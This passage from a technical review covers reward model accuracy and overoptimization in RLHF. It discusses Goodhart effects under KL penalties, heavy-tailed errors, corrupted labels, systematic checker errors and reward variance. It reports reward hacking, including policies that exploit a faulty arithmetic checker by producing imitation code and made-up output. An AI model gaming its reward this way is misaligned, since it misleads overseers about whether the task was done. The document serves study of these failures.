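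Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so this proxy's results hardly distinguish between the two logarithmic forms. The team enlarged the training set by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each, so the benefit of more comparisons includes the benefit of more varied prompts. They selected or reweighted up to 8,192 samples per prompt and left policy training for future work.

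### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL budget limits how much probability can shift, but a small shift may be enough if the reward model gives a few answers extremely high scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely in this way if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$.

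For example, suppose that under the starting policy, the probability of a score above $x$ is $1/x^3$, so one answer in $10^{18}$ scores above a million. A policy that gives such answers once in 100,000 times raises its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence from the starting policy of only 0.0003 nats. If the probability fell as $e^{-x}$ instead, giving answers that score above a million equally often would raise the average by 10, with a KL divergence of about 10 nats. With a heavy tail, a policy can reach any average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence by occasionally giving answers with high enough scores.

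If the proxy's enormous scores are errors, gold reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues showed that, when gold reward is light-tailed, it returns to the starting policy's level as the KL divergence goes to zero, even while the proxy's score grows without limit. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. They proved that such policies exist but did not show that training will find them. They thought it more likely that both reward and KL divergence would grow during training.

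They also proved that loosening the penalty raises the optimal policy's gold reward without limit if error and gold reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and gold reward has no upper limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and it is not enough for errors to average zero at every level of gold reward. In their counterexample, gold reward is normal with variance 1. The reward model has normal errors with variance 4 on answers within one standard deviation of the average and no errors on the rest. The highest scores then go mostly to near-average answers with large errors, so gold reward returns to average as selection for high scores gets stronger.

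Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model and 16,000 answers from a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case among the random strings. A deliberate search for high-scoring strings found nothing worth exploiting, since giving the best one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Heavy tails are therefore probably not what made the 2022 curves bend. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that errors and quality were not independent, and that the answers the proxies overrated most were also poor.

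Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made a proxy's scores heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. They then trained a policy with GRPO and a KL penalty, and used a stronger reward model to supply the gold reward. With the transformed scores, gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point.

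This transformation never changes which of two answers scores higher, so the original and transformed reward models have the same accuracy on any set of pairs. Best-of-n would also choose the same answers with either. The choice between them matters only with an optimizer that uses the size of the scores.

Zhang and colleagues got smoother results by replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on answers whose probability has increased many times over. In the example with scores above a million, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 18 nats, compared with 0.0003 nats for the KL divergence.

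### Rare errors in an accurate reward model

Heavy tails are not necessary for an accurate reward model to train a bad policy. Suppose half the starting policy's answers are good, with a gold reward of 1, and half are bad, with a gold reward of 0. The reward model scores all of them correctly except for one bad answer, which it scores 2. The starting policy gives that answer once in 10,000 times. Among pairs that contain a good and a bad answer, the reward model misranks one in 5,000, so its accuracy is 99.98%. The exact solution to the training objective gives these results:

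| Penalty coefficient $\lambda$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 7.2 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 9.2 | 0.00 |

Best-of-16 does very well here, with a gold reward of 0.998, because the overrated answer rarely turns up among 16 samples. A long run with a weak penalty produces that answer almost every time. A less accurate reward model that made many small mistakes, but never scored a bad answer far above a good one, could easily train a better policy at $\lambda = 0.05$.

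Theorists call this an error–regret mismatch, where regret is the gold reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible one. A small enough average error still guarantees low regret. If the reward model's average error on the data is $\varepsilon$, and every possible answer makes up at least a share $q$ of the data, then the error on any one answer is at most $\varepsilon/q$. At worst, the reward model overrates the highest-scoring answer by $\varepsilon/q$ and underrates the best one by the same amount, so choosing the highest-scoring answer loses at most $2\varepsilon/q$. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0002 and $q$ is 0.0001, so this bound is 4, but the largest possible loss is 1. Most long answers are far rarer than one in 10,000, which makes the bound even weaker.

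Researchers can also account for gaps in a reward model's data by training the policy on a pessimistic estimate of the reward. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao for rewards that are linear in known features. A policy trained on the ordinary fitted reward can fail, while one trained on the pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data cover the relevant answers well enough.

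### Alternatives to limiting distance

A KL penalty applies equally to all movement away from the starting policy, whether or not the reward model is reliable in that direction. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty also leaves a faulty reward in place and only shrinks the set of policies that can exploit it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tests a method that instead keeps the policy to answers like those in the reward model's training data. With this method, gold reward kept rising at KL divergences where policies trained with an ordinary penalty had already begun to overoptimize.

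Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, penalize large gradients instead of distance from the initial policy. They argue that a reward model's false peaks are often narrow, so small changes to an answer alter its score sharply. In one run, where a language model judged solutions to school mathematics problems, the policy's gradients grew just as true performance collapsed, and penalizing large gradients prevented the collapse. Across their experiments, this method worked better than a KL penalty. However, their theory assumes a continuous space of answers, which language models do not have, and the method may not help with errors that are broad and flat.

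The value of a KL penalty also depends on the starting policy. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), which studies training on automatically checked rewards, a stronger penalty reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty pulled the policy toward the starting policy, which was worse than what training would have reached.

Developers can also keep updating the reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that retraining the reward model $k$ times at equal intervals would raise gold reward by $\beta d \log k$ if the coefficients stayed the same. Collecting new labels each time is expensive, so Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update part of the reward model using the policy's internal activations instead of new labels. Adding this to RLOO raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval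 2, a benchmark of instruction following, by 5.2–8.0%.

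## Two ways of making a reward model less accurate: short training and corrupted labels

Two studies from October 2024 deliberately made reward models less accurate, whereas Gao and colleagues had improved theirs. Chen, Zhu and colleagues cut reward model training short in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* and found that moderately accurate reward models trained the best policies. Wen, Lou and colleagues corrupted the training labels in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* and found that more accurate reward models generally trained better policies, though two reward models with similar accuracy could give quite different results.

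### Stopping reward model training early

Chen and colleagues used QA-Feedback, a dataset of questions, supporting passages and answers in which people had marked the errors. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) introduced the dataset and three kinds of reward model. One checks each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, one checks each sentence for factual errors, and one scores the whole answer for completeness. Chen and colleagues built all their reward models from Longformer, a small language model for long texts, and varied the number of training steps. They used three more reward models to evaluate the trained policies.

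| Quality | Training steps | Accuracy of reward models | Accuracy of evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 2–1,256 | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Relevance | 2–2,852 | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Completeness | 30–5,730 | 44–70% | 70.9% |

For the relevance and factuality reward models, accuracy is the share of text segments they label correctly. Only the completeness model learns from comparisons between answers.

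The policies were three sizes of T5, an early family of Google language models. The team trained them with PPO at a penalty coefficient of 0.3 and stopped any run whose KL divergence passed 20. For every quality and policy size, the policy with the highest evaluator score was trained with a reward model of moderate accuracy.

Chen and colleagues think that highly accurate reward models cause overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give more suitable rewards and steadier training. But they measured accuracy on test data, where an overfitted reward model would have done worse. A reward model that is accurate on test data could still be inaccurate on a trained policy's answers, a question the team left for future work.

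The differences between the best reward model and the most accurate one do not suggest a single mechanism either. With the smallest policy, the best reward model for relevance gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate one, and the policy stayed closer to its starting point. For factuality, the rewards were higher but less variable, and the policy moved further. For completeness, they were lower but more variable, and the policy again moved further.

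### Other explanations for the paradox

Longer training also tends to spread a reward model's scores more widely, even after its rankings have stopped improving, because the Bradley–Terry loss favors wide margins. This probably affected the completeness reward. The published settings list a single standard deviation for it, 8.3, and a scale of 0.3. If the team divided every reward model's scores by 8.3 and multiplied them by 0.3, a gap of 8.3 points between two answers became a reward gap of 0.3. At a penalty coefficient of 0.3, the optimal policy then raises the odds of the higher-scoring answer by a factor of 2.7. A reward model with less training might rank the two answers the same way but score them only 0.83 points apart, and the factor would then be 1.1. PPO also rescaled the rewards during training, which may have offset part of this difference.

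The relevance reward is always plus or minus 0.3 and the factuality reward plus or minus 0.5, so their spread depends on how often the reward model finds an error. The standard deviation equals the full size of the reward if the model finds errors in half the segments, but is less than half that if it finds them in 5%. After only two training steps, a factuality reward model was already 64% accurate, probably because it gave nearly every sentence the more common label. If that label was "no error", the policy earned 0.5 for nearly every sentence and could gain reward by writing more of them.

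Changing the number of training steps changes other properties of the reward model along with its accuracy, a problem known in causal inference as multiple versions of treatment. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of those other changes. Razin and colleagues later proposed low reward variance as a reason an accurate reward model can train a policy poorly.

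Another weakness is that the evaluators were hardly more accurate than the best reward models under test. Two classifiers that are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, agree on only 58% of cases. A policy that closely matched the most accurate reward model's preferences could therefore score lower because of the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator and the reward model made the same mistakes, that policy would instead score too high, making the paradox less likely to appear. Without human judgments of the policies, it is hard to know which effect was larger.

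An answer can also score higher on one quality without being better. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback* found that the three rewards compete. Removing the factuality reward from training raised the relevance score from 0.516 to 0.716, but it lowered the factuality score from 0.825 to 0.640 and made answers about a quarter shorter.

Chen and colleagues also used one random seed, evaluated policies at regular intervals and selected the top performers, so chance could affect which reward model appeared best. Suppose ten reward models all train equally good policies on average, and chance decides which policy scores highest. A reward model other than the most accurate one will come first in nine experiments out of ten. The highest of the ten scores will also be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so the winner will look clearly better than it is.

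The agreement across three qualities and three policy sizes is harder to explain by chance. But the nine results are not independent, because the policy sizes share their data, evaluators and seed. A better test would be to choose one moderately accurate and one highly accurate reward model in advance, match the spread of their scores, and train several policies with each.

### Flipping labels

Wen and colleagues kept the amount of reward model training the same and varied label quality. They gathered 112,400 preference pairs from eight open datasets and trained ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B, each on a copy of the data with a different share of labels flipped at random. The flips were nested, so copies with 10% and 30% flipped would disagree on 20% of the labels. They also used the same Llama model as the starting policy.

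Each reward model took a turn as the gold reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gives 90 ordered pairs from ten reward models. For each pair, the team measured how often the proxy ranked answers as the gold model did, and how well a policy optimized against the proxy scored under the gold model. They expressed the second quantity as a normalised drop ratio:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

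Here $J$ is average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies come from optimizing against the proxy and against the gold model with identical settings. If the proxy raises gold reward from 2 to 5 and the gold model raises it from 2 to 6, the ratio is 0.75. Higher is better, despite the name. Zero means no improvement, and a negative ratio means the policy got worse. Adding a constant to the gold scores or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the ratio unchanged, so results under different gold models are comparable. But a small denominator makes the ratio erratic, and Wen and colleagues saw more extreme values with PPO than with best-of-n.

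They measured accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*, and used its 2,733 distinct prompts for the policies as well. Best-of-n chose among 1,280 answers per prompt, and PPO ran without a KL penalty.

| Optimizer | Spearman correlation | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,280 | 0.753 | 0.633 |
| PPO | 0.610 | 0.517 |

The Spearman correlation compares the ordering by accuracy with the ordering by normalised drop ratio. It is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated. The mean reciprocal rank is closer to the choice a developer makes. For each gold model, the policy from the most accurate of the nine proxies is ranked among the nine policies, and the metric is the average of one divided by that rank. It is 1 if the chosen policy always ranks first, 0.5 if it always ranks second, and 0.31 on average if the proxy is picked at random. Choosing by accuracy is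 better than guessing under both optimizers, but it often misses the best policy.

Wen and colleagues expected the weaker result for PPO, since best-of-n stays closer to the starting policy and is more stable. It is less clear how far to trust the difference, because the 90 pairs are not independent. They reuse ten reward models and ten policies per optimizer, and each accuracy figure appears twice, since swapping the proxy and gold models doesn't change how often they agree. A 95% confidence interval around 0.61 would run from roughly 0.46 to 0.73 with 90 independent pairs, but from about zero to 0.90 with ten.

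An appendix to the study gives a hint of the real variation. There the team repeated the PPO experiment with the same reward models and several KL penalties:

| KL penalty | Spearman correlation | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| 0.01 | 0.501 | 0.495 |
| 0.05 | 0.669 | 0.396 |
| 0.10 | 0.627 | 0.375 |

The row without a penalty has the same stated settings as the main PPO experiment, but its Spearman correlation is 0.484 instead of 0.610. This difference of 0.13 is nearly as large as the 0.14 between best-of-n and PPO. It also casts doubt on the apparent benefit of a moderate penalty, especially since the mean reciprocal rank fell while the correlation rose. Wen and colleagues suggest that a penalty makes PPO more predictable but also limits the policy trained on the best proxy.

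Testing whether the optimizer moderates the effect of accuracy requires comparing the average gain from the same rise in accuracy under each optimizer. A difference in correlation is not enough, even if it is real, because correlation also depends on how much results vary between runs. If PPO adds more random variation, the correlation can fall even when a ten-point rise in accuracy brings the same average gain or a larger one.

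### Which test prompts and answers predict the policy

Wen and colleagues then kept the reward models and policies the same and changed only the data used to measure accuracy. They first split the prompts by category. Each number below is the Spearman correlation between the reward models' accuracy on one category and the policies' results on the same or a different category. "Chat hard" contains chat prompts with deliberately difficult comparisons.

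| Policy results on | Accuracy on chat | Chat hard | Code | Math | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best-of-n** | | | | | |
| Chat | 0.529 | 0.682 | 0.573 | 0.557 | 0.657 |
| Chat hard | 0.493 | 0.682 | 0.583 | 0.538 | 0.655 |
| Code | 0.504 | 0.634 | 0.717 | 0.456 | 0.646 |
| Math | 0.288 | 0.343 | 0.244 | 0.610 | 0.282 |
| Safety | 0.515 | 0.705 | 0.521 | 0.497 | 0.687 |
| **PPO** | | | | | |
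| Chat | 0.349 | 0.500 | 0.441 | 0.192 | 0.611 |
| Chat hard | 0.314 | 0.484 | 0.434 | 0.202 | 0.576 |
| Code | 0.384 | 0.450 | 0.527 | 0.371 | 0.459 |
| Math | 0.185 | 0.275 | 0.238 | 0.145 | 0.313 |
| Safety | 0.359 | 0.521 | 0.442 | 0.332 | 0.533 |

Under best-of-n, accuracy predicts results better within the same category than across categories, with average correlations of 0.65 and 0.52. The difference is large for math, where results correlate at 0.610 with math accuracy and 0.282 with safety accuracy. Under PPO, the averages are 0.41 and 0.38, so matching the category hardly helps. Math accuracy is the worst of the five predictors of math results under PPO, with a correlation of 0.145.

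The likely reason is that best-of-n treats each prompt separately, so a reward model's mistakes on safety prompts cannot change which math answer is picked. PPO updates one set of weights using all the prompts, so if the reward model overrates long, cautious answers to safety questions, the policy may start to answer math questions that way too. Wen and colleagues suggest this influence only as a possibility. Random variation in PPO could explain part of the result, but it should shrink all the correlations by a similar proportion, which would leave an advantage of about 0.09 for matched categories instead of 0.03. Training a separate policy on each category would directly test whether the categories influence each other.

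Next, the team had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the accuracy test's prompts, either by rewording them without changing the meaning or by writing new prompts in the same category. Rewording had little effect on the correlation under best-of-n, but under PPO the correlation fell steadily as the share of rewritten prompts grew. It is a little odd that PPO results depend on the exact prompts but not on matching categories, and with ten reward models, some of this may be noise.

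These results concern how well an accuracy test predicts the quality of the policy. They do not show that the prompt distribution changes the effect of accuracy, because nobody trained a policy on different prompts. A developer could use these results to choose test prompts, but not to choose training prompts.

Changing which model wrote the test answers had mixed results. Among four models that supplied answers, the one about to be optimized gave the lowest correlation under best-of-n (0.644) and the highest under PPO (0.648). RewardBench's original answers, which came from a mixture of models, gave 0.753 under best-of-n and 0.610 under PPO. Testing on answers from the model about to be optimized may help little because training soon changes what it writes, so the reward model ends up scoring different answers.

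The quality of the answers mattered more. Wen and colleagues sorted many answers to each prompt by gold reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs matched a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, and a top answer with a middling one for PPO. The team argues that PPO pushes the policy further toward the top answers, so the reward model must be right about those. This explains the PPO result better than the best-of-n result, because best-of-n also selected strongly, choosing one answer out of 1,280.

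Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Calibration error, which measures how far a reward model's confidence is from its accuracy, was almost unrelated to the policy's results.

### Random labels and random rewards

With the independent, normally distributed noise that Gao and colleagues considered, accuracy determines how much of a rise in the proxy's score carries over to gold reward. Wen and colleagues calculated this relation numerically, but it also has a simple form. If $d$ is the share that carries over,

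$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

An accuracy of 70% gives a share of 0.35, and 80% gives 0.65. In the best-of-n experiments, gold reward hardly fell when the uncorrupted reward model was the gold model, as expected from pure noise. But when the gold model was the one with 15% of its labels flipped, gold reward fell for nearly every proxy, and proxies of similar accuracy behaved differently. Evidently, flipping labels at random did not produce purely random errors in the scores.

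The Bradley–Terry formula shows how flipped labels bring a reward model's scores closer together. If people prefer the better answer with probability $p$ and a share $\alpha$ of labels is flipped, the better answer is labeled as preferred with probability $(1-\alpha)p + \alpha(1-p)$. For a true score gap of 2, $p$ is 0.88. Flipping 30% of the labels lowers this probability to 0.65, which corresponds to a gap of 0.63. With unlimited data, the reward model would still rank every pair correctly, but its scores would be much closer together. So flipped labels, like short training, change the spread of scores as well as accuracy.

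Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured how flipped labels shrink the average margin between chosen and rejected answers in two small reward models. The margin halved at 16% flipped labels in one model and at 33% in the other. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of one of the models by only 0.9 points.

The other part of the explanation is that real data are limited, so a reward model learns whatever simple patterns remain. As Wu raised the share of flipped labels from zero to 50%, where the labels carry no information, the correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A preference for length is a systematic error that a policy can exploit. In a PPO experiment from *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from 30% flipped labels moved further from its starting point than one whose reward model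 had learned from clean labels, and its gold reward declined late in training. Its win rate was 48.7%, compared with 74.3% for the other policy.

Noise in the rewards themselves differs from noise in a reward model's training labels. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained policies to write code and flipped the results of the automatic tests that supplied the reward. They drew new flips each time a prompt came up, so no answer was consistently overrated. When they flipped all the results for a prompt together with probability $p$, the expected training signal was the correct one multiplied by $1-2p$. At flip rates of up to 20%, performance stayed within a point of clean training on average, though the confidence intervals include losses of a few points. A trained reward model, by contrast, gives the same wrong score to the same answer every time,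 even if the label errors that caused it were random.

Random flips imitate careless annotators reasonably well, whose mistakes largely cancel out. If each of three annotators errs independently on 30% of pairs, their majority errs on 22%, and more annotators would lower this further. But if all three favor confident answers over correct ones, the majority does too. The damage also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu found that flipping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs reversed 40% of the reward model's preferences, while flipping them on the clearest 30% reversed 23%. Some systematic errors do little harm, though. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that consistent shifts in annotators' ratings hardly changed benchmark accuracy, probably because a shift that affects both answers cancels out in the comparison.

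### Systematic errors under control

Experiments with automatically checked rewards have since tested systematic errors directly. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on arithmetic and added chosen errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Moderate random errors slowed learning but made little difference to the final result. A checker that accepted any answer containing a particular word did lasting damage. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that the share of correct answers reached 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". Policies that learned to write "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, while those that learned to write "python" produced imitation code and made up its output.

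In one comparison, a checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, whether they were too high or too low. A second checker accepted them only on one side, so it made strictly fewer errors. It still trained a worse policy, especially with the larger of two models. Egashira and colleagues think the one-sided errors taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate consistently. The optimizer, prompts and starting policy were the same, so the more accurate reward caused the worse result, which is the effect Chen and colleagues were looking for.

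Errors in an answer key can also be systematic. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong reference answers rose, with measurable losses when 20–30% were wrong. Gupta and Joshi reconcile this with the smaller losses from random flips by pointing out that these wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes and so followed a pattern.

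Most of this evidence comes from checkers that give rewards of zero or one, so it may not fully apply to reward models with continuous scores. Egashira and colleagues found that the harm from an error was related to the starting policy. When they rewarded various three-token phrases, performance collapsed if the starting policy already used the phrase often and mostly in wrong answers. Phrases that were equally linked to wrong answers but rare at the start became rarer during training and had little effect.

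## The starting policy: reward variance and harmless errors

The phrases that Egashira and colleagues rewarded did lasting harm only when the starting policy already used them often. Two theoretical papers from Princeton help explain why a reward model's effect can depend on the starting policy. Razin and colleagues prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model trains a policy slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the policy's likely answers. Shang and colleagues prove that some reward model mistakes are harmless and others speed up training.

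### Why nearly equal scores slow training

Reward variance is the average squared distance between an answer's score and $V$, the policy's average score for that prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[(r(x,y)-V)^2\right], \qquad V=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]$$

If a policy gives two answers equally often, scores of 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.25, while scores of 0.51 and 0.49 have a variance of 0.0001. Both pairs of scores rank the answers the same way, so the accuracy is the same.

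The simplest case is a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number (a logit) for every answer and converts these numbers into probabilities. Without a KL penalty, the slope of the average reward with respect to one answer's logit is $\pi(y)(r(y)-V)$. Squaring these slopes and adding them up gives the squared length of the gradient:

$$\|\nabla V\|^2=\sum_y \pi(y)^2 (r(y)-V)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)(r(y)-V)^2 = \mathrm{Var}[r]$$

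The inequality holds because a probability is never smaller than its square. So when the variance is tiny, the objective is nearly flat around the starting policy.

A flat start would matter little if the slope soon became steep. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives shrink along with the gradient. For language models that write one token at a time, they prove that the time needed to raise any reward, including the gold reward, by an amount $\gamma$ is at least

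$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\left(\mathbb{E}_x \mathrm{Var}[r]\right)^{1/3}}$$

Time is roughly the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate. The factor $c$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights. Cutting the variance to a thousandth multiplies the minimum time by ten. The bound shows how time scales with variance, but it is far too loose to predict the actual training time because $c$ shrinks with the square of the maximum answer length, which is about 260,000 for the 512-token answers in the experiments.

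The bound uses the average variance over the training prompts, so the choice of prompts also matters. If a reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, its variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate. This variance is zero on prompts that the policy always or never gets right. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes earlier methods that drop prompts with very high or very low success rates, or sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance.

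### How an accurate reward model can be slow

For any starting policy, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow. It puts every answer in the right order but gives the likely ones almost identical scores. They also construct an almost completely inaccurate reward model that makes training fast. It scores one very good answer far above the rest and gets the order of the others wrong, so with 1,000 possible answers it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. Training with it takes time at most proportional to one divided by the good answer's starting probability. The full theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so at each level training is fast with some reward models and slow with others. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

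A third theorem shows that which of two reward models trains a policy faster can depend on the starting policy. An invented example with three answers illustrates both results. Answers A, B and C have gold rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. An accurate reward model scores them 1, 0.1 and 0, and a flawed one scores them 0.1, 1 and 0, which puts B above A. Starting policy P gives A 2% of the time and B and C 49% each. Starting policy Q gives B 2% of the time and A and C 49% each.

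For policy P, the accurate model's average score is $0.02 \times 1 + 0.49 \times 0.1 = 0.069$. Its variance is

$$0.02 \times 0.931^2 + 0.49 \times 0.031^2 + 0.49 \times 0.069^2 = 0.020$$

The speed at which gold reward starts to rise is $\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,(r(y)-V)(g(y)-G)$, where $g$ is gold reward and $G$ is its average under the policy. For policy P, $G$ is 0.461, and the three terms are 0.0002, 0.0033 and 0.0076, which add up to 0.011. The other cases work the same way:

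| Starting policy | Reward model | Reward variance | Initial speed of gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Accurate | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| P | Flawed | 0.248 | 0.108 |
| Q | Accurate | 0.248 | 0.120 |
| Q | Flawed | 0.020 | 0.012 |

Policy P trains ten times as fast with the flawed reward model as with the accurate one, while the reverse is true for policy Q. Measuring accuracy on each policy's own answers would not reveal this reversal, because the flawed model correctly ranks 96% of pairs of different answers sampled from either policy.

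The length of training matters too. Starting from policy P, the flawed model raises gold reward to 0.8 in about 6 units of time, while the accurate one needs more than 40. But the flawed model leads the policy to B, so gold reward cannot exceed 0.9. The accurate model leads it to A and overtakes the flawed one shortly before time 50. These theorems concern speed, so they matter most for runs that stop early, which are common in practice. A limit on training steps is therefore a factor separate from the KL budget.

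The theorems also simplify training in two ways. The second and third assume tabular policies, in which training on one answer teaches the policy nothing about the others. A language model that learns to avoid one rambling answer, however, will probably avoid similar ones. All three theorems assume exact gradients, which average over every possible answer, while real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the variance a hundredfold but also amplifies the noise in that estimate. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that this kind of rescaling did not change their results.

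### Variance and accuracy in trained reward models

To test the theory, the team started from Pythia-2.8B, an open language model they had fine-tuned on example answers. They used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the gold reward and trained five reward models on its labels, varying the share of prompts whose answers came from the starting policy. The other prompts kept their original answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Answers from the policy being trained are called on-policy, and answers from elsewhere are called off-policy.

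They made a sixth reward model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the training prompts. This leaves the ranking of answers to each prompt unchanged, so the model is perfectly accurate but has low variance.

| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
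| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Shrunken ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (gold) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Before measuring variance, the team divided each model's scores by their standard deviation across 5,000 answers, ten to each of 500 prompts. Each variance figure is therefore roughly the share of a model's score variation that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For ArmoRM, this share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which can't help a policy choose among answers.

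They trained the policy with RLOO at a KL coefficient of 0.05, with three runs per reward model. They then correlated the reward models' properties with the policy's gain after one epoch, which covered half the prompts. The first row below gives the Pearson correlations, and the other rows come from repetitions with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy. The last column uses a simple average of variance and accuracy.

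| Experiment | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | −0.507 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | −0.070 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.259 | 0.050 | −0.507 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | −0.176 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, scores scaled differently | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.033 | 0.808 |

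Each correlation uses only six reward models. With six independent points, the 95% confidence interval is 0.07 to 0.98 for a correlation of 0.834, and −0.93 to 0.52 for one of −0.507. Variance alone did much worse with the smaller policy. In the third row, this is partly because the five trained reward models had similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755. The combined measure did better there, which makes sense because training a policy requires scores that are both clearly different and mostly right.

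In the main experiment, reward variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five trained reward models in the same order, so we cannot tell from those five alone which property matters. Only the shrunken model separates variance from accuracy, and no developer would train such a model. Training directly on ArmoRM is a more natural test, because ArmoRM has lower variance than any of the five trained models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of those five raised the ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM itself.

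This advantage did not last, as gold reward leveled off sooner with the trained reward models and sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward at a lower KL divergence. A developer with few training steps may therefore do better with a high-variance reward model, and one who must keep KL divergence low may do better with an accurate one.

Off-policy accuracy was a poor guide to how well a reward model would train a policy. The reward model trained without on-policy data had the highest off-policy accuracy of the five, so a benchmark made up of other models' answers would have ranked it first, but it had the lowest on-policy accuracy. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind trained policies badly and tended to cause overoptimization.

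### The same reward models with different policies

A second experiment used four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. For starting policies of about 1 billion parameters, the best reward model depended on the policy. For each of three policies of about 3 billion parameters, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B produced the highest average gain, though its lead for one of them was within the noise.

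The reversal is clearest between GRM-Llama-3.2-3B and RM-Tulu-V2-8B. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scores higher on RewardBench (90.9 against 74.5) but is slightly less accurate on UltraFeedback answers (83.8% against 86.0%). The last three columns show the figure for RM-Tulu-V2-8B minus the figure for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B.

| Starting policy | Gain with GRM-Llama | Gain with RM-Tulu | Difference in gain | Difference in variance | Difference in on-policy accuracy (points) |
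|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.173 | +0.025 | +0.016 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.320 | +0.042 | +0.038 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.097 | −0.027 | −0.024 | −0.7 |
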